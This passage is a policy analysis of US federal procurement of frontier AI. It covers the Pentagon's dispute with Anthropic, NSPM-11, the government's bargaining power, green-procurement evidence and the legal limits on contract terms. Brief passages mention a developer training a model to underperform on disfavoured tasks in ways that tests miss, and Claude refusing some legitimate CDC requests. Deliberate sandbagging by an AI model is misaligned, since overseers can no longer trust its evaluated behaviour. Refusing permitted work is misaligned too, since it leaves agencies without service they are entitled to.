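As of early December 2026, Claude is still excluded from the Pentagon's systems under the 2018 act. Civilian agencies can buy it because Lin's rulings stopped them from carrying out the president's ban. GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October.

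Even the Pentagon has not applied the exclusion consistently. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

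### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

While the lawsuits continued, President Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, covers AI systems across the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security work. OMB's civilian memoranda exempt these systems.

The memorandum sets a standard for the technology and another for the companies that supply it. The AI that agencies adopt must be:

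- reliable, meaning that it performs as required without failure under given conditions
- robust, meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions
- steerable, meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives
- controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and correct it when needed

People who work on AI safety want much the same properties. Agencies must also test systems rigorously and fund research on all four properties. These are conditions on the developer's product, and some could be useful safeguards.

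Under the standard for companies, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Anthropic's two restrictions may not have broken this rule. The rule covers a company's "capability" to prevent use, and Anthropic could not block any use of a model it had already delivered to the Pentagon. The memorandum also does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". But a developer that filtered requests on its own servers, or trained a model to refuse certain military tasks, could more easily break the rule.

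Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This penalty also covers work a company does as a subcontractor. Section 2 also calls for frontier models to be available "without delay" and forbids unlawful surveillance, so an official could in principle cite it against a developer that withheld a model or one that helped to spy on Americans illegally. The memorandum doesn't define a pattern or specify how many incidents make one.

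Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it. They must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The same document rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarises it as an attempt to lead in safe AI development while using AI for national security. A framework issued with the Biden memorandum banned some government uses, such as removing humans from critical steps in decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump also rescinded the memorandum's "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The Biden memorandum lasted more than 16 months after the change of government, much longer than OMB's civilian AI memoranda.

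Several follow-up documents will determine how much changes in practice. All were due by early October.

| Document | Due | Why it matters for limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons | 3 September 2026 | Sets how much human judgement an attack requires |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | Should follow OMB's civilian rules where appropriate |
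| Classified annex | 3 September 2026 | Covers sensitive national security issues |
| New buying procedures for models from several vendors | 3 October 2026 | Would make it easier to replace a developer that refuses a term |
| Baseline security practices for AI | 3 October 2026 | Could add conditions on developers |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October 2026 | Could show whether a model is fit for a particular use |

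The public may never see the annex, which is classified, or the security practices and testing methods, which officials must submit for White House review before any publication.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that President Trump's references to civil liberties are only "lip service". The memorandum does require agencies to obey the Constitution and privacy law, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

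### The case for leaving lawful use to elected officials

The government's main argument is democratic accountability. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House traces military authority to the voters, who elect the president who commands the military. Voters can remove a president whose military policy they dislike, and Congress can cut funding, but neither can easily hold a company's chief executive responsible for a usage policy. If each supplier set its own rules, the same operation might also be allowed with one model and forbidden with another.

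The government also has a practical argument, which is that commanders have to know a tool will work when they need it. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to phone them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is accurate, it strongly supports the government's position, because an operation might not be able to wait for a company's answer.

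A limit meant for the general public can also obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

The government's fear of hidden limits is harder to dismiss than its claim about remote shutdown. A developer could train a model to perform worse on tasks the developer disapproves of, and tests might miss this because they sample only some of the model's behavior. But this fear applies to every developer, including those that accept all lawful uses, so it supports testing all of them more than it supports excluding one.

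These arguments justify buying from another company, but they give much weaker support to Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### The case for vendor limits where law is thin

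An all-lawful-uses term protects people only as far as the law does. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) told the appeals court that existing law is inadequate for the surveillance AI makes possible. Agencies already hold huge amounts of sensitive data, and they can buy more from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. A shortage of analysts used to limit what agencies could learn from this data. A model could assemble a profile of every person in it, possibly without anyone breaking a law.

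The law on autonomous weapons leaves even more to officials. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Because the directive is department policy, the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. A developer that agrees to whatever the directive allows is therefore also agreeing to any future changes to it.

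The developer may also know more than its customer about where the model fails. Amodei presented the weapons restriction as a judgement about what Claude could do reliably rather than about how to fight wars. Buyers accept such limits from other manufacturers, such as an aircraft's maximum load. The comparison works less well for surveillance, because Anthropic objected mainly that the practice would be wrong.

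One weakness of developers' limits is that a company can drop them whenever it likes. Anthropic gave up most of its own during the negotiations. Competition makes this more likely, since a developer that refuses to drop its limits may lose the work to one that agrees. Refusing still has some value, because it made the Pentagon state publicly that it wanted no contractual limits beyond the law and drew attention to gaps that Congress could fill.

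I suspect many people's views on this dispute depend on whether they trust the current government.

With the politics reversed, a developer might refuse to let a Democratic administration use its model to enforce environmental or civil rights law. Anyone who would object to that refusal needs a reason for treating Anthropic's restrictions differently. The best reason is that mass surveillance and autonomous killing could do severe and irreversible harm before voters or courts could respond.

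### The limits of governing military AI by contract

Tillipman, the procurement scholar, doubts that contracts can adequately govern how AI is used, whichever side writes the limits. In her March 2026 essay on military AI, she argued that agreements between the government and individual vendors lack the public deliberation, democratic accountability and durability of legislation. Hegseth's rule of 9 January illustrates her point, since he set it without a vote in Congress and his successor could reverse it the same way.

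A developer's limits are also hard to enforce. Suppose Anthropic had kept its surveillance restriction and a military analyst then used Claude to monitor Americans in bulk. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so it would probably learn of the breach only from a leak. If the restriction were in its agreement with a contractor such as Palantir, it would also have no direct claim against the Pentagon.

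The technical controls Tillipman prefers, such as a model that refuses a task or a filter on the developer's servers, work without a lawsuit. But they are also the most exposed to NSPM-11, so the president has left developers freer to keep limits they cannot enforce than limits they can enforce.

Rozenshtein, the law professor who wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, filed a brief in support of Anthropic. So did four technology trade associations and the Foundation for American Innovation, which had criticised GSA's draft clause. The court's docket, as reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters could believe that Congress, rather than a developer, should decide how the military uses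 AI and still object to the Pentagon's treatment of a company that said no.

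## How much bargaining power the government has

The fourth premise of the argument for procurement is that the government has enough bargaining power to get the safeguards it asks for. Its power is smaller than its nearly $1 trillion in annual procurement suggests, because little of that money buys AI and even less reaches frontier developers, whose sales to other customers have grown enormously. The government can probably get terms that cost a developer little, or that apply only to a government version of a product. But a condition that restricted a developer's whole business could easily cost the developer more than its federal sales are worth.

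### What agencies spend on AI

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* analyses 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, the most agencies could spend if they exercised every option and placed every order the contracts allow. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed to pay, $7.2 billion, about 8% of that total, and they may never spend much of the rest.

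Spending is growing fast from a low base. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, puts obligations at only $675 million in its 2024 count.

The Pentagon accounts for three-quarters of the contracts and 98.9% of their potential value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all other agencies. OMB's civilian memoranda don't apply to national security systems, so they may govern only a small part of federal AI spending.

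These figures are rough. A search for "AI" in contract descriptions will miss a chatbot added as an upgrade to office software, and probably most classified work. It will also include contracts in which AI plays a minor part. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* identified $5.6 billion in obligations over those three fiscal years, with 72% from defence. The total depends heavily on what a researcher counts as AI, since this is far more than $675 million.

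Frontier developers appear to receive little of this money directly. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the organisations that dominate total contract value. These five contractors mostly sell software, research and staff time, and none is a frontier developer. A developer gets a share only when a contractor pays to use its model.

### The federal share of developers' revenue

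Anthropic's revenue is now public because the company has filed to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would total $67.8 billion.

According to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that rate. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)), and using that figure would make the government's share slightly smaller.

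The best evidence on government sales comes from statements Anthropic's executives made when the company sued the Pentagon in March. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report in The Standard, summarises them. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, expected it to bring in more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue in 2026, with more than $150 million of that tied to existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Recurring revenue is the yearly value of continuing contracts at a given moment, so it can differ from a year's actual sales. The public-sector figure may also include customers other than federal agencies.

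The table gives five estimates of the federal share, each based on different assumptions.

| Assumption about federal money | Amount per year | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's expected public-sector sales, minus the Pentagon contracts | $350 million | Anthropic's third quarter, times four ($67.8 billion) | 0.5% |
| All of Anthropic's expected public-sector sales | $500 million | The same | 0.7% |
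| The same sales | $500 million | Anthropic's first quarter, times four ($18.9 billion) | 2.6% |
| All federal AI obligations, averaged over 30 months, go to Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.9 billion | Both companies' third quarters, times four ($107.8 billion) | 2.7% |
| All $7.2 billion falls in one year and goes to the two companies | $7.2 billion | The same | 6.7% |

A reasonable range for the federal share of developers' revenue is about 0.5% to 3%, and the lower end is more likely. The 2.6% estimate is the sales Anthropic hoped for divided by its revenue from before its business more than tripled. The last two estimates count money as developers' revenue even though most of it went to contractors, and the last one also counts 30 months of commitments as one year's. An agency's order for a model might not appear in the contract data, so even 6.7% isn't a strict upper limit. But federal AI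 spending would make up a large part of developers' revenue only if it were several times larger than the Brookings count and went mostly to developers.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $500 million about every three days. Discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). To keep its prices competitive, the company gave up more revenue in one quarter than it had expected to earn from the public sector in a year.

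Federal sales could grow. Ramasamy reported that Anthropic's recurring revenue from the public sector quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected that it would reach several billion dollars within five years. But Anthropic's total revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, so government sales would have to grow very quickly to keep their share.

The government can be an important customer even at 1% of revenue, because most other customers are small too. Only about 250 customers pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year. Federal agencies would probably be among the company's larger customers if they bargained together through GSA, but they would have less influence if each negotiated alone.

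### Models for a dollar

GSA bargained for the whole government in 2025, but mainly over price. Its OneGov programme, which negotiates directly with software makers, reached three agreements that August. The first offered OpenAI's ChatGPT at $1 per agency (GSA 2025). Within about two weeks, GSA also announced Claude at the same price for all three branches of government, for up to a year (GSA 2025), and Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency (GSA 2025).

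If 100 agencies had taken all three offers, the developers would have earned a combined $247. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and giving roughly 3.5 million federal employees wider access to AI tools. The developers presumably set low prices to win customers who would pay more later.

Agencies that paid only a dollar had little bargaining power. If a developer had refused to share its test results, an agency could have threatened to cancel, but the developer would have lost only that dollar and the hope of future sales. Agencies usually have to pay extra for terms that commercial customers don't get, and these deals had no real price to adjust in exchange. Agency staff also got used to the tools. Most employees at OPM use a language model, and taking it away would disrupt their work more than it would hurt the vendor.

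The cheap offers also let agencies try several rival models at once. OPM's staff have ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Jamison reports that Adam Starr, the agency's chief information officer, wants to keep several tools so that vendors "compete for our business every day". An agency whose staff can switch to another chatbot the same day is much better placed to insist on a contract term than one with a single supplier.

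FedScoop reported that all three deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026, although GSA had originally described the Gemini offer as valid through 2026. The renewals announced since then have changed the government's bargaining position.

| Model | 2025 price | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage prices from 1 October 2026, for 27 months |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% discount, announced in October 2026 |
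| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | No renewal announced by mid-September 2026 |

Under the new ChatGPT agreement, agencies pay for what they use, so OpenAI loses revenue if they stop. That gives agencies a little more influence than they had when the price was a dollar. The agreement has no minimum order or spending commitment, so agencies are free to leave, but they also have promised OpenAI nothing in return for better terms. An agency that wanted more safety testing could offer a guaranteed volume of business in exchange.

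OpenAI accepted GSA's AI terms for protecting government data as part of the agreement, even though it was selling at half price. A developer that already has separate accounts for its business customers can probably meet such terms fairly cheaply, so this is weak evidence about what it would accept on testing or release decisions. State, local and tribal governments can also order under the agreement, which could extend GSA's terms to buyers that federal rules don't cover.

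### What revenue leaves out

The government's opinion of a company can matter to the company's other customers. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk threatened far more revenue than the Pentagon's own contracts were worth. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

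Paul Smith, the company's chief commercial officer, gave examples:

- More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it.
- The dispute had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract in half.
- A partner had replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales.

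Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm, since it was asking a judge for urgent help. Its quarterly revenue then rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17 billion by the third quarter, so any loss was small beside its growth. But that growth doesn't prove the warning wrong, because a court suspended the president's ban and one of the two designations within weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company still warns in its share filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections.

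Threatening to damage a company's reputation is a stronger form of pressure than ordinary purchasing power, but it is harder to use for a safeguard. The threat is credible only if officials are prepared to carry it out, and they then risk losing a good supplier and ending up in court. Such a threat could also force a developer to remove a safeguard, as the Pentagon tried to do.

Government approval may also help a company in more ordinary ways. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024, which suggests it values the distinction. Classified work lets a developer's staff learn from problems that no private customer has. A developer that has gone through vetting for a facility clearance will also want to keep the government as a customer. But because clearances take so long, the government has fewer suppliers to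 choose from for classified work than for office chatbots.

Direct sales figures also omit the models that agencies use through other companies. According to press reports cited by Brookings, the Pentagon used Claude through its contract with Palantir during the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The contract data would record that spending under Palantir's name. A developer can also sell through a cloud company's marketplace, where the agency's payment may be part of a much larger cloud bill.

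Contractors matter even more as customers themselves. Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon. Those companies buy AI for their own engineers and offices, so a flowdown clause that covered such use could affect many sales in which the government is not the buyer. The table's estimates based on Anthropic's public-sector sales would not include this business. Adding it would raise the share of revenue the government can influence, perhaps by a lot, but the increase can't be calculated from Anthropic's public figures.

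### When a condition reaches every customer

A safeguard required by a federal contract would do more good if the developer extended it to all its customers. Whether the developer does so depends largely on whether the safeguard is in the model itself or in the software around it. A developer typically trains one model and sells it to many customers, so a safeguard added to the model before release benefits all of them. But the developer can switch safeguards in the surrounding software on or off for each customer, so it could limit them to the government.

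| Government condition | Where the developer does the work | Who probably benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Once, on the shared model | Everyone, if the developer fixes what it finds |
| Document how it trained the model | Once, in a report | Everyone, if the developer publishes the report |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Wherever it stores the weights | Everyone only if all copies get the same protection |
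| Keep customer data out of training | In account settings and storage | The government |
| Block certain kinds of output | Often in filters around the model | The government |

Developers already sell separate government versions of their AI products, which lets them meet a federal condition without changing what they sell to anyone else. Claude for Government is designed for sensitive unclassified work and has the security controls for FedRAMP's "High" level. Google sells Gemini for Government, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT in environments that FedRAMP has authorised. A government version can also have fewer safeguards than the public one, as the Pentagon's version of Claude did.

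Keeping a separate version for the government costs money, so developers will sometimes find it cheaper to apply a condition to everyone. They are most likely to do this when the condition requires a fixed amount of work, such as writing one more test report, and least likely when it makes the product slower, less capable or later to market, because they would then lose private sales.

The limit may be low. A safeguard that applied to the whole product and reduced Anthropic's revenue by 1% would cost $678 million a year at the third-quarter rate, more than the $500 million the company expected from the entire public sector. Profit is a better guide than revenue, because government customers also cost money to serve. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin, $500 million of sales would yield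 $75 million in profit, or about 0.1% of the company's total revenue. A developer thinking only of current federal profits would refuse any safeguard that cost more than that.

That estimate is probably too low. Training a model costs the same with or without government customers, so losing them would reduce profit by more than the average margin implies. The calculation also ignores future sales, reputation and contractors. And a developer may have other reasons to adopt a safeguard, such as staff who care about safety or a state law that requires something similar. Still, pausing a major release for a month could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the government doesn't buy nearly enough to make that worthwhile.

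### Evidence from green buildings

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, provide unusually direct evidence on whether government purchasing rules change what private buyers do. They studied California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme run by a nonprofit organisation. The rules did not apply to private developers, so if private developers adopted LEED faster in those cities, the rules might be the reason.

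Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, which could produce the same pattern. So the researchers matched 26 cities that adopted a rule by 2008 with 180 that didn't, based on population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and other measures of environmental preference. The researchers excluded California's four largest cities from this comparison, though all had adopted rules, because no other city was a suitable match.

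| Outcome | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities without one |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private LEED registrations for each year of the rule | 2.1, or 30% | 0.15, or 12% |
| Extra building professionals with LEED accreditation for each year | 9.2, or 22% | 0.7, or about 10% |

The effect was large, since the percentages compare each year's increase with the average city's total for 2001 to 2008. The results for neighbouring cities are useful because officials there had adopted no green rule and so were less likely to be quietly favouring green projects when they issued permits.

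The evidence is less certain than the table suggests. When Simcoe and Toffel compared trends within each city before and after its rule, they still found an increase in private registrations in the adopting cities, but it was no longer statistically significant. The increase remained significant in the neighbouring cities, where the sample was larger. Professionals in those cities had begun to get accredited faster before the rules took effect, perhaps because of public discussion.

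The study also tested why private builders responded. The effect was no larger in places with more environmentally minded residents, which suggests the rules didn't work by making people aware of LEED. The better explanation is that builders and suppliers had been waiting for each other. Architects had little reason to learn the standard until someone wanted certified buildings, and builders didn't want to pay for certification while few architects knew how to do it. City governments became the architects' first reliable customers. The study cites a similar finding by the economist Kenneth Corts, that government purchases of cars able to run on ethanol led more local filling stations to sell the fuel.

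Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about applying their green-building results where the government buys only a small share, where the investment has few direct benefits, or where standards are already mature. Federal, state and local governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, while federal agencies provide perhaps 1% of frontier developers' revenue. Builders could also earn more from green buildings, because certified ones rented for 3% to 5% more. A bank has little reason to pay for proof that a model won't help a stranger make a biological weapon, though it might pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

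The third condition is more favourable, because standards for testing AI are still immature and buyers often can't tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one. If GSA specified one good method, private customers could ask for the same report without designing their own test. Something similar happened in cybersecurity, where large defence contractors demanded CMMC certification from some suppliers that didn't strictly need it.

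Choosing a standard has risks, though. Simcoe and Toffel warn that a sharp threshold can lead suppliers to do just enough to pass, including some who would otherwise have done more. A developer that now runs its own extensive tests might cut back to only those the government requires. Developers may also help write the standard and have an interest in keeping it easy.

The most promising spillover may be a larger supply of independent testers, who would play the role that accredited architects played in California. Agencies could require an outside evaluation of every frontier model they buy, which would give testing organisations steady work and a reason to train more staff. Insurers, banks and state governments could then hire them too. But testers would depend on a handful of powerful frontier developers for access to models, whereas an architect in California could find another client.

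## How far the law lets the government reach as a buyer

Bargaining power helps only if the government can lawfully ask for a safeguard and enforce it. The fifth premise, that a contract can carry enforceable terms that matter for frontier risks, depends on both conditions. Agencies have broad legal authority to set conditions on a model they buy. A president would have a much weaker legal basis for using contracts to govern the rest of a developer's business, and few people can enforce even a lawful term.

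### The Procurement Act and the link test

Presidents who attach conditions to contracts across the government usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Section 121(a) lets the president issue policies that he "considers necessary to carry out" the act, as long as they are consistent with it. The act's purpose, stated in section 101, is to provide an "economical and efficient system" for buying. Congress can attach almost any condition to federal purchases, so the dispute over presidential conditions is about how much of that power Congress gave the president.

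Some appeals courts read the two sections together and conclude that the president can require anything with a close enough link to economy and efficiency. Others treat section 101 as merely a statement of purpose, which would let the president only direct how officials use their powers under other sections.

The link test comes from a case about inflation. In 1978 President Carter set voluntary limits on wage and price rises across the economy, and his officials required companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they complied. A company that broke the limits could lose its contract and its eligibility for new ones. Labour unions sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the programme by six votes to three. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn*, Wright (1979) found for the court that there was a "sufficiently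 close nexus" between the limits and likely savings to the government, because suppliers that held down their prices would charge agencies less and lower inflation would cut costs later. He added that the ruling did not "write a blank check" for the president.

The same court later applied the test generously. In *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003), it upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about union dues, even though the order might have raised the government's costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* concludes that even an "attenuated link" may be enough.

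Even with a close link, a condition is invalid if it conflicts with another statute. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from giving contracts above $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The same appeals court struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (Silberman, 1996) because federal labour law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. No comparable statute currently gives AI developers a right to avoid safety conditions, but Congress could pass one.

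### The vaccine and minimum wage rulings

President Biden issued orders under the Procurement Act requiring contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 and to pay them at least $15 an hour. Regional appeals courts, called circuits, disagreed about both orders. The table also includes a 2026 ruling on his order requiring union agreements for large construction projects.

| Condition | Circuit and year | Ruling | What happened next |
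|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Fifth, 2022 | Against the president: so major a step needed clear authority from Congress | – |
| Vaccination | Sixth, 2022 | Against: section 101 grants no power | – |
| Vaccination | Eleventh, 2022 | Against, but the two judges in the majority did not share their reasoning | In 2026 the same court treated the main opinion as not binding |
| Vaccination | Ninth, 2023 | For, under the link test | The court vacated the ruling once the dispute was moot |
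| $15 wage | Tenth, 2024 | For, under the link test | The Supreme Court declined to hear the case |
| $15 wage | Ninth, 2024 | Against: section 101 grants no power | The Labor Department asked the court to vacate the ruling |
| $15 wage | Fifth, 2025 | For | The court vacated the ruling after President Trump revoked the order |
| Union agreements | Eleventh, 2026 | For | The builders asked the full court to rehear the case |

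*Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed*, a post on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, points out that the Supreme Court has never decided how far the president's power extends. An older Justice Department opinion reported that every court to consider the question had found the power broad, but that stopped being true in 2022.

Judge Britt Grant made the most detailed case for a narrow reading in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). She argued that a statement of purpose cannot create powers that the rest of a statute withholds. In her view, the act lets agencies set "specific, output-related standards" for what they buy, and a rule about the health of every contractor's workforce is too far removed from that. She noted that Congress usually legislates when it wants contracts to serve a wider social aim.

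Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez drew the opposite conclusion from the same text in *State of Texas v. Trump* (Ramirez, 2025). She reasoned that section 121(a) lets the president carry out "this subtitle", and that the subtitle includes section 101. She upheld the $15 wage because better pay could plausibly improve the quality and reliability of contractors' work. The court vacated her opinion less than two months later, so it no longer has force as precedent.

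The most recent ruling favours the president. In *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration*, Pryor (2026) refused to block Biden's order on union agreements, which the Trump administration has kept and which covers federal construction projects worth at least $35 million. He relied partly on a provision that lets agencies put restrictive conditions in a solicitation when their needs require it. Grant had read that provision as a limit on agencies, but Pryor read it as a power whose use the president can direct. The order also allowed exceptions when an agreement would restrict competition or fail to promote efficiency.

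Most federal AI spending comes from the Pentagon, where the law is less clear. *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (The Government Contractor, 2022) notes that the main defence procurement statute has no equivalent of section 101, but that presidents have cited only the Procurement Act for orders covering both civilian and defence contracts.

### Two possible AI terms

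Suppose a president orders agencies to put one of two terms in every contract for a frontier model:

- The vendor must report serious incidents involving the model the agency bought.
- The vendor must apply a safety policy to every model it develops, including those it never sells to the government.

The reporting term would probably survive under any of these readings. An agency needs to know when a product malfunctions, and the term concerns the quality and suitability of that product. It resembles the output-related standards that Grant accepted. A court might object to details, such as a definition of "incident" broad enough to cover every wrong answer, but probably not to the reporting requirement itself.

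The company-wide policy is much harder to defend. Its supporters could cite *Kahn*, because Carter's limits applied to a contractor's prices and wages generally, not just on government work. They could also argue that a disaster involving one model might bankrupt the supplier or interrupt the government's service. A developer often builds its next model with the same staff, code and security systems, so weak safeguards in one project could affect the model an agency buys later.

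But Wright's reasoning depended on likely savings, so officials would need evidence that the policy made the government's own purchases cheaper or more reliable. The wider public benefit of preventing a catastrophe would not be enough by itself. The term would probably be unlawful under Grant's approach because it regulates conduct outside the purchase.

Pryor's approach gives the president more deference, but he was reviewing a condition on how contractors carried out the government's own projects. A policy covering models not sold to the government lacks that connection. It would also be more vulnerable under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance, though Pryor doubted that the doctrine applies when the government acts as a buyer. The judges in *Chao*, a labour-law case, took a view less favourable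 to the government, treating a condition that covered all procurement as regulation rather than ordinary purchasing.

I think courts would uphold the first term and probably strike down the second if a developer challenged it. A narrower version would be more likely to survive. For example, an agency could require security wherever the developer stores the purchased model, even if the same building holds other models. Congress could remove most of the doubt by authorising the broader policy by statute.

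### Commercial terms and competition

Even a term within the president's power can be difficult to include in a commercial purchase, which is how the government usually buys AI. Since 1994, federal law has required agencies to prefer commercial products where they meet the government's needs. As far as practicable, contracts for those products should contain only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that match customary commercial practice. An agency that wants any other clause generally needs a waiver from its own officials, supported by market research.

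The exception for executive orders lets the White House require contract terms that are not customary, an option individual contracting officers do not have. If a president revokes the order, a safeguard loses that legal basis, but it could remain in contracts if it had become customary by then. State law may help make safeguards customary, because a federal reporting term will look less unusual as companies build the incident-reporting systems that California's SB 53 requires.

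Current policy pushes agencies further towards commercial buying. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) describes an OMB memorandum intended to increase it, and the firm reports that the proposed FAR rewrite would also encourage and streamline it. Both measures will probably make agencies' purchases faster and unusual AI terms harder to justify.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 also limits what the government can demand as a buyer. It generally requires "full and open competition", and agencies may restrict who can bid only as far as their needs require. A company that considers a term unduly restrictive can protest to the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, but it usually has to do so before bids are due.

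The dispute over union agreements shows that a president's order can survive even when contract terms written under it are removed. By May 2026, builders had persuaded agencies or judges to remove the requirement for such agreements in 34 protests, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures* (2026). In a leading case, agencies had cited only the president's policy and ignored their own research, which found that the agreements would reduce competition.

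An agency that copied an AI safety clause into every solicitation could lose in the same way. It would be safer if it recorded why each system needs the safeguard and how many vendors can meet it. If only one developer could pass a required test, the agency would need an especially good explanation. This work requires skilled procurement staff, and many agencies have lost theirs.

### Limits on penalising speech

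The government has more freedom to reject a vendor over its terms than to punish one for its public statements. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from being terminated in retaliation for speaking on public matters. Courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a contracting party, using a test first developed for public employees.

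In Anthropic's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this more lenient test applies only when the government uses contractual powers, such as ending an agreement. The court applied ordinary retaliation law to the wider campaign against the company. Under that law, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech. The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the government's motive in its related case, so the boundary between a contract dispute and a speech dispute remains unsettled.

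Safety terms could also raise a speech problem if the government used them to tell developers what to believe. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for but could not make recipients profess its views as their own. A contract that required a test report would be legally far safer than one that required a developer to declare publicly that advanced AI threatened humanity.

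### From a broken promise to a remedy

Suppose a vendor promises to test its model for help with biological weapons and give the agency a report every year. If the report is late, incomplete or false, the agency can escalate in stages:

1. Before the award, the vendor makes representations about its product and testing. The contracting officer should put the important ones into the contract, because a claim in a sales presentation may be hard to enforce.
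2. The agency inspects what it receives. Under the standard commercial terms, it can require the vendor to repair or replace a defective product, or perform a service again, at no extra cost. It can seek a lower price if correction isn't possible, but it must act within a reasonable time after finding the defect.
3. The agency can reject an invoice for work that doesn't meet the contract. This works best if the contract makes the test report a separate deliverable with its own price.
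4. If the vendor still doesn't comply, the contracting officer normally sends a notice giving it time to fix the problem, and can then terminate the contract for cause.
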